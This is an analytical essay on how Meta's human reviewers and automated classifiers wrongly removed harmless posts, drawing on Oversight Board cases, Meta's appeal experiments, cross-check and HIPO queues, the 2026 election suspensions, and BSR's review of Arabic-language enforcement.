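In two more recent cases, the second review never took place. The Oversight Board's *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts* (2025) concerns two Instagram carousels from the United States, both shared during Eating Disorders Awareness Week. One user posted a personal account of an eating disorder in 2023, with photographs and thanks for support. The other, who identifies as a mental health professional, posted advice in 2025 on how to talk about people who seem underweight. In the third image, this user told readers not to guess someone's clothing size or comment that a person might be wasting away.

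Meta's software flagged the personal story in March 2025, more than two years after it was posted, and flagged the third image of the advice post the day after publication. Reviewers upheld both flags, judging that the posts promoted eating disorders, although Meta's rules allow people to share their experiences and raise awareness.

Missing context does not explain these errors well. The reviewer of the personal account could see the whole carousel. The reviewer of the advice post could see only the third image, but the Board found it hard to understand how anyone could have thought that image broke the rules, even in isolation. Like other counter-speech, the image repeated harmful remarks to discourage people from making them.

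Meta's records contain slightly more about these decisions than about the wampum belt. The reviewer of the personal account found that it spoke "positively" about an eating disorder, a violation that carried no strike. The reviewer of the advice post chose the more serious finding that it encouraged an eating disorder, and the user received a severe strike and a 30-day ban on going live and posting advertisements. Both reviewers chose a particular kind of violation, which suggests that they misread the posts. They may still have deferred to the flag, though, since a reviewer who trusted it would also have had to choose a violation.

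Both users appealed, and this time the first appeal reviewers correctly found no violation in either post. The posts then went to a second review, following the practice Meta had described in 2023. The images failed to load in the reviewers' tool, so nobody could complete the reviews, and Meta left the removals in place.

These cases fit the earlier pattern only in part. People confirmed wrong machine flags, but the appeal reviewers who could see the posts did not repeat the mistake. Each post had one reviewer against it, one in favour of it and one who could not judge it because their screen was blank. Meta resolved the tie in favour of removal, although the third reviewer had not endorsed it. Meta could have returned the post to the queue until someone could see it.

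The Board asked Meta 14 questions about its rules on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders and how it enforces them, but Meta answered none. The Board therefore could not establish what had caused the errors, whether Meta had repaired the tool or how many other posts the fault had affected. Meta restored both posts and cancelled the strike after the Board selected the cases.

### What Meta's appeal experiments tested

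In the Wampum Belt decision, the Board asked Meta to test whether reviewers become more accurate when they know that a user has contested the earlier decision. It also suggested letting users explain their posts at the same time. Meta thought that telling reviewers about the earlier decision would bias them.

A reviewer who knows that a colleague removed a post may defer to that decision, assuming there was a good reason for it. But knowing that the user appealed may also make the reviewer slow down and look for whatever made the user think the decision was wrong. The effects of knowing about the removal and knowing about the appeal are difficult to separate, because a user can appeal only after a person or software has decided to remove the post.

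According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding a Post Depicting Indigenous Artwork*, the company had already run two relevant experiments. In June 2018 it let people request a second appeal and write whatever they liked in a text box. The reviewers knew that someone had already reviewed the content. Only 2 percent of the information users supplied supported overturning the original decision. In most of the rest, users disagreed with Meta's rules or denied breaking them, and some consisted of half-finished phrases or expressions of anger. Reviewers could not always verify even the relevant comments.

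In December 2020 Meta added a menu of reasons for appealing, including "I think Facebook misunderstood the context or intent of my post", and again provided a text box. This time the results suggested that extra context could affect the outcome of appeals. Meta published no figures on how large the effect was.

The 2 percent figure measures how many comments were helpful, not how many mistakes they could help correct, so it isn't a strong argument against asking users for context. Suppose 1,000 people each wrote a comment and 20 of the comments were helpful. If 200 of the removals were wrong, the comments could have helped correct at most a tenth of the errors, but if only 40 were wrong, they could have helped correct up to half. Meta did not say how many of the removals were wrong, so it is unclear how useful the text box is.

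The users who stood to gain most may also have been a small minority. Most people who break a rule can add only that they disagree with it, but someone who posts counter-speech can point to something specific. The artist could have written that the title was a quotation and that the belt commemorated the children at Kamloops, and a reviewer could have checked most of that against the post.

Neither experiment answered the Board's main question. In the 2018 experiment, reviewers both received comments and knew about the earlier review, and Meta reported no comparison with reviewers who had only the comments. It did not say what reviewers knew in the 2020 experiment. It also did not report whether either design made decisions more accurate. A change in outcomes could mean that reviewers restored more harmless posts or more violating ones.

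A simple test could show whether telling reviewers about an appeal improves their decisions. Policy experts would first agree on the right answer for a set of removed posts that included both violations and counter-speech. Meta would then send the same posts to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and tell only one group about the appeal. If the informed group restored fewer harmless posts, Meta would have evidence of the bias it feared. If it restored more of them without restoring more violations, the Board's request would have been justified. Adding users' comments in a separate pair of groups would show how much of any improvement came from the users' explanations.

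### What became of the Board's requests

Meta classed the study of informed second review as "work Meta already does". In January 2022 it promised to explore further experiments. In its next quarterly update, Meta (2022) said it expected to start designing a third experiment in the first half of the year. This would test more detailed menus, which could list the exceptions to the hate speech policy as options. In the same update, Meta marked the Board's request as needing no further updates. In January 2023, the Oversight Board (2023) judged that Meta had not published information showing that it had carried out the recommendation.

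By September 2024, according to the Board's paper on automation, Meta had launched features that let users add context when they appeal, and these were helping millions of people. That number shows that many people wanted to give reviewers context, but it doesn't measure how often the context correctly changed a reviewer's mind. In its November 2025 eating disorder decision, the Board was still asking for users to be able to explain that a post fell under an exception to that particular policy.

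The Board also asked Meta to test how accurately reviewers judge counter-speech, including whether accuracy depends on where they work. Meta said this would be difficult because it had no ready sample to test. When reviewers find a post harmless, they do not record whether the user was condemning hate speech, using a slur about themselves or saying nothing offensive. Recording this would take time and reduce the number of posts they could review. Experts could build a sample by hand, but they would need to agree on the right label for each post and collect enough posts to give meaningful results.

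In May 2022, Meta (2022) expected to complete an accuracy assessment by the end of the year that would record which hate speech exception applied to each post. In its August update, Meta (2022) instead reported a test of hate speech enforcement in general, declared the recommendation complete and said there would be no further updates.

The test used 20 pieces of content from one of Meta's largest markets for hate speech. Reviewers at five sites, including sites run by three outside vendors, gave 3,000 responses. Accuracy varied by no more than about 5 percent across the sites, and Meta found no statistically significant difference between them.

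This is some evidence that location doesn't matter greatly for hate speech as a whole. But 3,000 responses to 20 posts is an average of 150 per post, so we can measure reviewers' performance on those posts precisely and learn little about their performance on others. Meta did not say how many of the 20 posts were counter-speech. If just one was, a site where every reviewer misjudged it would score only five percentage points below a site where every reviewer got it right. If reviewers at all five sites misjudged it, that post would create no difference between the sites' scores.

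Meta also did not say whether any of the sites was in the market the posts came from. If none was, the test compared only reviewers from outside that market and could not show whether local reviewers would have done better. The Board needed that comparison to interpret the Wampum Belt case, and it would later have helped with the abortion posts. In January 2023 the Board gave this recommendation the same assessment as its recommendation on informed second review.

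Outsiders cannot yet tell whether Meta's newer system for measuring reviewers' accuracy is any better. According to the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil*, a 2026 decision about hateful content that Meta had wrongly left up, the company had still not shared any data from the system. Even the comparison across languages that the Board wants would not show how often reviewers mistake condemnation for hatred unless Meta also labelled the counter-speech in its samples.

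## News posts that stayed removed after extra checks

Ordinary reviews and appeals miss some mistakes, so Meta has added further checks for posts where a mistake would do more harm than usual. News posts are strong candidates for these checks, because a report restored a month late has lost most of its readers. But the Oversight Board has described three of these checks failing on news posts.

Cross-check keeps a post online while more people look at it. The High-Impact False Positive Override, or HIPO, is a queue for finding mistakes among posts that Meta has already removed. In Dynamic Multi Review, several people judge the same post and the majority decides.

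### A protest video in cross-check

Meta can remove an ordinary post as soon as a reviewer decides it breaks a rule, but its cross-check programme adds further reviews before removal. According to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Somaliland Current Affairs* (2025), the programme has two parts. Sensitive Entity Secondary Review covers accounts on Meta's internal lists, which can include governments, media organisations, businesses and users whose posts Meta has wrongly removed before. General Secondary Review can apply to anyone's content. Software ranks decisions by factors such as topic sensitivity, the severity of the supposed violation and the risk of a wrongful removal, to determine which ones people should look at again.

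In July 2022 a Cuban news platform with cross-check status posted a video on Instagram, around the first anniversary of nationwide protests against the government. In the video, a woman calls on other women to join her in the streets. She says Cuban men cannot be counted on to defend people facing repression, and describes them as "rats" and "mares" carrying urinal pots. Users played the video more than 90,000 times.

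The Oversight Board's *Call for women’s protest in Cuba* (2023) gives the sequence of reviews:

| When | Who or what assessed the video | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022, seven days after posting | Classifier for hostile speech | Flag for human review |
| The next day | Moderator | Violation, but the video stays online |
| 12 July 2022 | First cross-check reviewer | Violation |
| 24 February 2023 | Second cross-check reviewer | Violation, and Meta removes the video |
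| 26 February 2023 | Appeal reviewer | Removal upheld |

A backlog in the cross-check queues caused the delay of more than seven months. This worked in the platform's favour, because the video stayed online through the anniversary and long after most people would have stopped watching it. If the queues had moved quickly, Meta would have removed the video in mid-July, when it mattered most. The same delay would have been a serious problem if the video had been a real call to violence.

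Meta itself thought the four human reviews were right, which explains their agreement better than deference does. Each reviewer could also have deferred to an earlier finding, since the first moderator had the classifier's flag and the video reached the cross-check reviewers only because a moderator had already found a violation.

In most of the earlier cases, Meta restored the post once the Board took an interest, but this time it defended the removal. Its hate speech rule prohibited dehumanising comparisons between people and animals that a culture regards as inferior, and Meta called rats a "classic example". It considered a "spirit of the policy" allowance but concluded that the video broke both the letter and the spirit of the rule. Meta also said it protects all groups in the same way, so it would not make an exception for a speaker whose group had less power than the people she was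 insulting.

The removal was therefore an error according to the Board, whose finding Meta disputed. The Board read the woman's words as a qualified statement, the permitted category that had already caused problems in the Swedish case. A qualified statement can describe how members of a group behaved during a specific historical event. She was describing how Cuban men had behaved since the protests of July 2021 began. Experts on the region told the Board that Cubans use these phrases colloquially to mean cowardice. On this reading, she was trying to shame men into joining the protests.

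The Board has the more convincing account of what the woman meant, but it is less clear whether Meta's rule allowed her to say it. A careful reviewer could have removed the video without relying on the classifier. The rule listed comparisons with animals alongside unqualified statements about behaviour, and a reviewer who saw "rats" as a comparison might not have asked whether the statement was qualified. The same experts also said that Cubans often use the word for "mares" as a homophobic insult, although they thought it meant something different here.

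The Board repeated its earlier view that Meta's guidance on qualified statements made it almost impossible for at-scale reviewers to decide correctly. After the user appealed, nobody sent the video to policy or subject experts, though they might not have helped, given the position Meta later took.

In this case, the Board also repeated two earlier requests. It asked Meta to bring more regional and language expertise into the levels of cross-check where people make the final decisions. It also asked for a list that protects users such as human rights defenders, separate from the one that protects Meta's business interests.

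### An Urdu newspaper in the HIPO queue

Software gives each post in the HIPO queue a priority score, and reviewers look for wrongful removals and reverse them. A backlog hurts the user because the post stays offline while it waits for review.

In January 2022, India's largest-circulation Urdu newspaper reported on Facebook that Taliban spokesman Zabiullah Mujahid had announced that schools and colleges for women and girls in Afghanistan would reopen in March. The post linked to a fuller article on the newspaper's website and received about 300 views.

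According to the Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022), the first review began after a Facebook user clicked "report post" on 20 January but did not complete the complaint. The click triggered a classifier, which assessed the post as a possible violation of the rules on dangerous organisations and sent it to a reviewer.

An Urdu-speaking reviewer removed the post the same day for praising the Taliban. Meta gave both the page and its administrator two strikes, one of them severe. The administrator could not create public posts for three days and faced a longer ban on livestreaming and advertising. The newspaper appealed the next day, and another Urdu-speaking reviewer also found a violation.

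Both reviewers could read the post, and nothing in the Oversight Board's account suggests that they saw only part of it. They may have deferred to the flag, but Meta's definition of praise is enough to explain their decisions, because it included speaking positively about a designated group. Meta's internal guidance listed as another example content that "seeks to make others think more positively about" such a group. A report that the Taliban would let girls go back to school might well have that effect. The Board said it understood why two reviewers had seen the post as praise.

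The same policy allowed people to report on terrorist organisations, but Meta required them to make their intention clear and removed posts when it was in doubt. Newspapers don't usually state that intention in their posts. A report of a Taliban atrocity was unlikely to look like praise, but a newspaper that reported a promise from the Taliban government could lose the post, and its administrator could lose the ability to publish for a few days. The newspaper had only reported that the spokesman made this promise, which the Taliban did not keep.

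After the failed appeal, the post entered the HIPO queue, but nobody reviewed it. Fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers worked on HIPO, and Meta's software had given the post a lower priority score than others in the queue. Meta restored the post on 25 February, 36 days after removing it, because the Board had selected the case. The company accepted that the post was news reporting, cancelled the strikes and lifted the longer ban, but the three-day ban had expired weeks earlier.

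Whether 50 reviewers are enough for Urdu, which about 230 million people speak, depends on how many Urdu posts Meta wrongly removes. The order in which reviewers take the posts also matters. If 1,000 removed posts enter a queue each day, reviewers may have time for only the 600 with the highest scores. A post that ranks 700th today will then face another 1,000 posts tomorrow, and roughly 700 of those will rank above it, so it will probably never get a review. The Cuban video did eventually reach the front of its queue.

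Earlier mistakes could make this worse. If the score depends partly on how likely a removal is to be wrong, two human decisions against a post would presumably lower its score. The queue would then tend to skip posts that every reviewer so far had misjudged, even though those posts most need a different kind of check.

Meta could reduce this risk by reserving some reviews for posts chosen at random. In the example, reviewers could take the 570 highest-ranked posts and a random 30 of the remaining 430. Most low-ranked posts would still go unreviewed, but Meta could estimate how many of them it had removed by mistake and, over time, compare error rates across languages and kinds of post.

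The Board asked Meta to add HIPO reviewers in all languages and to examine whether the ranking could better find mistakes in applying exceptions, such as the one for reporting. It also asked Meta to narrow the definition of praise and tell reviewers that news reports may include positive statements. The change to the definition may matter more than the number of reviewers, because a third Urdu speaker with the same guidance could easily have made the same decision as the first two.

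### Eight appeal reviews in Somaliland

Under Dynamic Multi Review, Meta sends a post that one person has reviewed to more reviewers, so that a majority agree before it acts. Meta uses this system only for some queues, depending on factors such as the severity of the violation and the number of reviewers available. Unlike the two-review rule, which covers decisions to restore posts, it can also require a second opinion on a decision to keep a post down.

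Majority voting works well when each reviewer is usually right. If three reviewers judge a post independently and each has an 80 percent chance of getting it right, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. But if a post is so confusing that each reviewer has only a 40 percent chance, the majority will be right about 35 percent of the time, and Meta would do better to ask one reviewer.

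In January 2025, a Facebook page in Somaliland that describes its work as freelance journalism published four straightforward posts in Somali. Somaliland is a self-declared republic that Somalia regards as part of its territory, and Somaliland's authorities put heavy pressure on local media. Two of the posts were about the president's foreign trips and mentioned that the authorities had prohibited media coverage. The other two were about an official ceremony and a political conference. Meta later agreed that none of the posts attacked anyone.

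This case began when two users, rather than an automated system, reported the page under the rules on hateful conduct and dangerous organisations. The page had about 90,000 followers. A reviewer decided that it was hateful and removed all of it. The same reviewer also removed the four posts, although nobody had reported them individually.

Taking down the page would have been wrong even if the posts had been hateful. Meta acted on all four posts at once, so the page would have received only one strike. To remove the page, the reviewer needed to find a violation in the page itself, such as in its name or description, and Meta found none when it looked again. Meta nevertheless lets one reviewer alone decide to remove a page.

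The page's administrator appealed against every decision. Dynamic Multi Review had been off for the first decisions but was on for appeals about posts, so each of the four appeals got two reviews. Six people handled the eight reviews, including the original reviewer, who received an appeal against one of their own decisions. Meta upheld all four removals, and no post got a third review.

Dynamic Multi Review was off for the queue that held the appeal over the page itself. The appeal never ranked high enough for a person to see it, and Meta's system eventually closed it.

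When the Oversight Board asked what had gone wrong, Meta had no further information about the reasons for the first decisions. It attributed the eight errors on appeal to reviewers' "lack of concentration due to fatigue" and to a fault in the review tool, which automatically completed a review if a moderator stepped away and left it open. The Board said it is unclear whether people finished all of the reviews.

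Eight reviews were recorded as supporting the removals, but some may have been recorded that way only because a moderator had left their desk. The images that failed to load in the eating disorder cases had a similar effect. Any count of how often reviewers uphold earlier decisions will be too high if it includes tasks that nobody completed. Meta could label these tasks and send them back to the queue.

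Fatigue is harder to assess as an explanation. If tired reviewers were guessing, they should have found some of the posts harmless. The Board hears only about failed appeals, but here the same page lost all four. Tired reviewers may instead have deferred to the first decision because that was easiest, but only if they knew what it was. Meta used to hide it from people hearing appeals, though the original reviewer may well have recognised their own case.

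Meta has since coached the reviewers and planned more training, including on "managing bias". Bias is a reasonable concern in a place whose political status is disputed, although Meta told the Board that fatigue and the tool caused the errors.

In this case, the first reviewer had no machine flag to trust, yet up to six people upheld the removal of ordinary news. When several reviewers uphold a wrong machine flag, the flag may therefore have had little influence on them, because tiredness or a faulty tool can lead to the same decisions. A single case cannot show how common this is, but the Board also found ten other appeals from Somaliland over removals that Meta then accepted were mistakes.

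Cross-check did not help either. The page was not on the lists for Sensitive Entity Secondary Review. General Secondary Review could have covered both the page and the posts, but Meta could not explain why neither got a higher level of review. It also declined to give the Board an overview of the East African journalists and media organisations on its lists, citing operational constraints and concern that people might misinterpret the data.

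### Meta's response in January 2026

The Board asked Meta, as it had after the Swedish case in 2023, to stop reviewers from hearing appeals against their own decisions. In its *Reporting on Somaliland Current Affairs Bundle* (2025, updated January 2026), Meta agreed only to assess whether this was feasible. The rule already applied to some appeals, but Meta said extending it would complicate its systems and risk technical errors, slower reviews and more appeals closing automatically. Meta might apply the rule only where it would help most, such as in teams that handle sensitive content.

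The concern about delay makes sense for languages with few reviewers. If only two people work on a language and one made the original decision, every appeal has to wait for the other. But in Somaliland, five people besides the original reviewer worked on these appeals.

Meta also said that the existing rule covers page appeals. In this case, the page appeal was the one that no human reviewed, so a rule about who may review it would have made no difference.

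The Board asked Meta to give priority in cross-check to all decisions to take down a page, and Meta agreed in part. It will aim to change the ranking in General Secondary Review so that profiles, pages and groups flagged for severe violations may go to specialised teams before Meta acts. The new ranking could have saved the Somaliland page only if Meta counts the supposed hateful conduct as severe.

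The Board also wanted Meta to find journalists in repressive places and put them on its protective lists before their posts are wrongly removed. Meta promised to add more journalists, human rights defenders and activists, but said it is hard to identify journalists proactively. Its staff currently add such people after someone flags past wrongful removals or an emerging risk of them. A little-known journalist may therefore lose posts before getting any protection. Meta said it would look for signals that could identify at-risk people earlier, but it set no target for how many to add.

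### Election errors in 2026

Cross-check came up again in October 2026, when the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for a series of errors before elections in the United States and Brazil. Their public statement does not rule on individual cases or describe any human reviewer upholding a mistaken automated decision. Meta's explanations of the two main incidents also point to software alone.

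The American incident involved No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump. Instagram suspended its account on 17 October, while the movement was holding events across the country to encourage early voting. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) reports that the account was offline for about 90 minutes and that the organisers could not post again until after 5 p.m. Meta first said that very frequent posting, sharing or commenting could trigger its automated systems. The organisers replied that they had posted only a handful of times in the previous day.

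Meta then gave a different explanation. It said a security system had mistaken activity from a tool using Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, for bot traffic. The tool had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags through the account at about four times the normal rate. According to Bloomberg's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026), Meta said an automated review found the mistake about an hour later.

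On 23 September, Meta blocked the advertising account of Brazilian President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's re-election campaign. Meta told Brazil's electoral court that its fraud detection had made an error and that it had restored access after just over an hour, according to the Brazilian broadcaster Band (*Meta admite falhas e remove perfis irregulares após ação de Lula*). Lula's campaign accused the company of favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta denied any political bias (Savarese, 2026, *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil*).

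In a less prominent incident on the same day, closer to the news cases, Meta took down the Instagram profile of Revelando Brasil, a journalistic project that had just published a popular video about alleged links between Bolsonaro and political scandals. Martins (2026) reported in *On Eve of Brazil Elections, Meta Content Moderation Decisions Raise Questions* that, according to the project, Meta told it only that the video broke the rules. The profile returned that afternoon, after a public outcry and what Meta called an "internal review". Meta did not say whether a person had made or confirmed the original decision, and without that information the case is not evidence of deference.

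The co-chairs asked why the No Kings accounts were not in cross-check, which they said ensures human review before a decision of this kind. They also thought Meta should have escalated the error over Lula's account to expert reviewers. Human review might well have prevented both errors, but the reviewers would have needed different information from people who judge posts. A reviewer can also mistake a burst of rapid requests for bot activity unless they know who owns the account and that a national protest is under way. Reviewers would also have to decide within minutes in case someone really had hijacked the account, so a queue like the one that held the Cuban video for seven months would be too slow.

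## Arabic posts and the reviewers who judge them

The two people who misjudged the Indian newspaper's Taliban report could read Urdu. Knowing the language is harder to define for Arabic. About 380 million people speak it, and its dialects fall into six major regional groups, according to *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026), a paper on software that detects hateful Arabic memes. A reviewer from Morocco may misread an everyday phrase from Gaza, and so may software trained on few Palestinian posts.

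Individual words are also hard to judge. An insult in one country may be harmless in another, and people reclaim slurs that others have used against them. "Shaheed" can describe a dead fighter or an accident victim, and it is also an ordinary first name. People posting news from Gaza can hardly avoid mentioning Hamas, which is on Meta's list of dangerous organisations. As with counter-speech, the same words and names also appear in posts that break the rules.

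Meta's software also learns from reviewers' mistakes. According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), a reply to an Oversight Board advisory opinion, the company automatically reassesses many classifiers for accuracy after each human review. Suppose reviewers mistake a harmless phrase from one dialect for a violation 70 percent of the time. The classifier learns to treat the phrase as a likely violation and flags new posts that contain it. Reviewers then confirm 70 percent of those flags, so the classifier appears to be right most of the time, even though every post was harmless and no reviewer deferred to the classifier.

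Meta sends reviewers posts that its classifiers handle badly, so that the classifiers can learn from the reviewers' decisions. This works if the reviewers judge the posts more accurately than the classifiers do. If reviewers don't know a post's dialect, their decisions may make the classifiers worse.

### Five reviews of a post about slurs

In November 2021, an Instagram account about queer narratives in Arab culture posted a carousel of pictures, each showing a word that people use to insult men they consider effeminate. The caption, in Arabic and English, said that the user had been abused with one of these words, did not "condone or encourage" their use and wanted to reclaim their power. The post therefore qualified for Meta's exceptions for slurs.

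The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) describes five reviews:

| Review | What led to it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| First | User report for nudity or sexual activity | No action |
| Second | User report for sexual solicitation | Removal for hate speech |
| Third | Appeal | Restoration |
| Fourth | User report for hate speech | Removal for hate speech |
| Fifth | Second appeal | Removal upheld |

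After the fifth review, a Meta employee happened to notice the removal and referred the post to an internal team, which restored it before the Board selected the case. The Board pointed out that posts in other languages, or from groups with few members who work at Meta, are much less likely to be noticed and restored this way.

The Board's account mentions no classifier, so the case is not evidence that reviewers deferred to a machine flag. All the reviewers were fluent in Arabic, so language was not the obvious problem, but three of them missed or discounted a caption that stated the post's purpose. Meta "did not speculate" about why.

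Meta's slur lists may have contributed. The company keeps a separate list for each market, defined by country and by language or dialect, and this post involved both the Arabic list and the one for the Maghreb, in north-west Africa. After the Board took the case, Meta removed one of the words from the Arabic list but kept it on the Maghreb list. A reviewer using the earlier Arabic list would still have found the word there. The exceptions should have protected the post even if the word was on a list.

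The reviewers also worked from internal instructions available only in English. Meta said this kept enforcement consistent worldwide and that all its reviewers were fluent in English. The Board replied that instructions built on the structure of American English may not suit Arabic, and asked for a translation into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety. A translation might help reviewers apply the exceptions, but the third reviewer reached the right answer without one.

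The user said that homophobic trolls mass-reported the account. Meta reviewed each report on this post separately, so every report created another chance of a mistaken removal. If each reviewer has a 20 percent chance of wrongly removing a post, the post has an 80 percent chance of staying up after one report but only a 33 percent chance after five. Deferring to an earlier reviewer could therefore protect a harmless post. If the fourth reviewer had followed the third reviewer's decision, the carousel would have stayed up.

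### A shared news post

On 10 May 2021, Hamas's military wing, the Al-Qassam Brigades, gave Israel until 6 p.m. to withdraw its soldiers from the Al-Aqsa Mosque and the Sheikh Jarrah neighbourhood in Jerusalem. Al Jazeera Arabic reported the ultimatum on Facebook with a photograph of two masked men wearing the brigades' headbands. A user in Egypt with more than 15,000 followers shared the report and added one word in Arabic, "Ooh".

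This case, too, began with a user report rather than a machine flag. According to the Oversight Board's *Shared Al Jazeera post* (2021), another user in Egypt reported the post for "terrorism", and an Arabic-speaking reviewer in North Africa removed it. The author appealed, but a routing error sent the appeal to a reviewer in Southeast Asia who spoke no Arabic, relied on a machine translation and upheld the removal. The author could not post for three days and could not livestream or advertise for 30.

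Both reviewers could see the whole post, including Al Jazeera's original caption, and the company could not explain why they had found a violation. A plausible reason is that Meta's policy counted passing on official communications from a group on its list of designated groups as support for that group. The policy made exceptions for news reporting and neutral discussion, but "Ooh" does little to show whether a post qualifies for either.

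The second reviewer's mistake is more obvious, but the Arabic speaker had already made the same one. Software could have influenced the appeal through the translation, which probably conveyed an armed group's threat more clearly than the tone of a one-word caption. The second reviewer may not have known about the first decision, since Meta hid earlier decisions from appeal reviewers at the time.

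Al Jazeera's own post stayed up throughout. Its page had cross-check protection, but that protection did not cover ordinary users who shared its posts. Facebook restored the Egyptian user's post after the Board selected the case. The Board then asked for an independent examination of whether Facebook moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias, including in its use of automation.

### BSR's review of May 2021

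Meta commissioned *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* from BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on sustainability and human rights. BSR published the report in September 2022. It interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by Meta's decisions, examined individual removals and account restrictions, and analysed internal data on human and automated enforcement.

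BSR could not calculate how many posts should have been removed, because nobody knew how many posts in each country broke the rules. It also judged the internal data too unreliable to publish in detail. The review is therefore better evidence that certain problems existed than of how large they were.

After adjusting for the number of Arabic and Hebrew speakers in Israel and Palestine, BSR found more wrongful enforcement in Arabic than in Hebrew. The rate at which Meta detected possible violations before anyone reported them was also significantly higher in Arabic. BSR attributed this mostly to Meta's policies on terrorist organisations, which partly reflect US law, and to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

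This difference in detection could produce more wrongful removals in Arabic even if reviewers were equally good in both languages. If reviewers wrongly removed 5 percent of the harmless posts they saw in either language, and software sent them 10,000 harmless Arabic posts and 1,000 harmless Hebrew ones, they would remove 500 Arabic posts and 50 Hebrew ones. BSR's finding therefore doesn't show that reviewers of Arabic trusted the software more.

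BSR suspected that judgments about Arabic were less accurate. It thought the Arabic classifiers were probably worse at Palestinian Arabic than at other dialects, because the dialect is less common and because the training data probably contained errors by reviewers who didn't know the language and culture well enough. It also thought Meta might not have sent posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. Hebrew is more standardised, and most of its speakers live in Israel, so reviewers of Hebrew were likely to know both the language and the context. BSR listed the classifiers and the assignment of posts to reviewers as possible causes for Meta to investigate, but published no error rate for either.

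Reviewers were also short of time. On peak days there were up to ten times as many cases as before, and staff told BSR that Meta had too few reviewers for either language. Wrongful removals left strikes on people's accounts, which stayed unless the user appealed.

BSR found unintentional bias, but no sign that Meta or its employees had intended to favour either side. Meta's policy banned praise of designated organisations, for example, even for their work in government. Because Hamas, a designated organisation, governs Gaza, Palestinians were more likely than Israelis to break the rule while talking about local politics, and the penalties were severe.

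Meta (2022) agreed to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of four others. It promised to study the feasibility of six and declined one about funding research into counterterrorism law. Meta said publishing its response did not mean it accepted BSR's findings. By then it had launched a Hebrew classifier and begun experimenting with one for Arabic dialects. When BSR asked it to assess the accuracy of its Arabic enforcement against dangerous organisations, Meta said it already had a "robust accuracy program", but gave no results.

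### Two kinds of failure over "shaheed"

People usually translate "shaheed" as "martyr", but it has a wider range of meanings. Meta treated it as praise whenever it referred to a designated person, even in news reports or condemnation. According to Meta, the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. Meta conceded that many people who used the word, particularly Arabic speakers, had not meant to praise anyone dangerous. In February 2023, it asked the Oversight Board for advice.

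The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024) includes the example of a resident who complains about the state of a local road. The road is named after a designated person, its name includes the title "shaheed", and the complaint repeats that name. Meta's rule required reviewers to remove the post.

In another example, someone describes a relative who died in a terrorist attack as "shaheed" and condemns the attackers, who are on Meta's list of designated entities. The post breaks no rule, because the relative is not on the list. But a reviewer could easily remove it after seeing the word near the attackers' names. The Board thought the blanket ban encouraged such mistakes by discouraging reviewers from considering context.

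An appeal reviewer who upheld the removal of the road complaint would have applied the rule correctly. More training or better knowledge of the dialect would not have saved that post, though either might have saved the tribute to the relative. An accurate audit would count only the tribute's removal as an error, so Meta could report very accurate enforcement while removing many harmless complaints, news reports and academic discussions.

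Meta told the Board that an automated classifier called "General Language – Arabic" conducted an initial review under the policy on dangerous organisations. The Board did not report how many removals of "shaheed" posts this classifier caused, how many of those removals people reviewed, or how many fell into each of the two groups.

After the Hamas attacks of October 2023, the Board commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all the rest described Palestinian casualties without mentioning any designated person or group. The researchers could see only posts that Meta had left up, so the sample would have missed any pro-Hamas posts Meta had already removed. The study is good evidence that innocent uses are common, but it can't show what share of the removals were unnecessary.

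A minority of the Board disagreed with lifting the ban. Some argued that it should stay because terrorist organisations use the word to glorify killers and attract recruits. Others wanted to be cautious because nobody had adequate data on the harm the word caused or on the number of unnecessary removals. The majority gave more weight to the ban's clear harm to free expression, and noted that no research had found a causal link between the word and violence.

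Meta had already narrowed its general prohibition on praise to "glorification" and "unclear references" in December 2023, but kept the ban on "shaheed". In July 2024, after testing the Board's proposal on real posts, it agreed to lift the ban. Under the new approach, Meta removes a post that calls a designated person "shaheed" only if it breaks another rule or contains one of three signals of violence:

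- a picture of a weapon
- a statement that someone intends to use or carry a weapon, or that others should
- a reference to an event that Meta has designated, such as a terrorist attack

Posts with these signals can still qualify for the exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation.

The resident could now complain about the road. According to Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025), the Board's data team found that the daily number of posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5 percent after the change. Fewer removals could explain the increase, but so could more news about deaths. The figure also leaves out posts with small audiences, which include most complaints about roads.

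Reviewers may make more mistakes under the better rule. Before, they only had to check for the word and a designated person, but now they must also look for signals of violence and consider exceptions. Even if this lowered Meta's measured accuracy, the policy could still be an improvement, because many posts that reviewers correctly removed under the old rule would now stay up.

### Reviewers who know the dialect

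BSR had recommended that Meta route posts by dialect. Meta (2023) reported that two years of data showed this routing would make enforcement more precise for the most severe violations. It also considered a classifier that would detect violations in particular dialects, and decided to add software that identifies a post's dialect.

The system was not ready when the war in Gaza began in October 2023. Meta (2024) said it had still routed Arabic posts more appropriately during the crisis. It launched the full system in November 2024, more than two years after BSR's report. According to Meta (2025), the system sends posts to the reviewers most likely to understand their dialect and adjusts to changes in demand. Meta expects it to reduce errors but has not published error rates from before and after the launch or the share of posts that reach a suitable reviewer.

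Better routing should keep Arabic appeals from reaching reviewers who don't know Arabic, as one did. But Meta had already used several signals, including dialect, to route the post about slurs to the Arabic and Maghreb markets, and three fluent reviewers still misjudged it. A reviewer can know what a slur means in Morocco without knowing whether an author is reclaiming it, or whether Meta's instructions allow the reviewer to say so.

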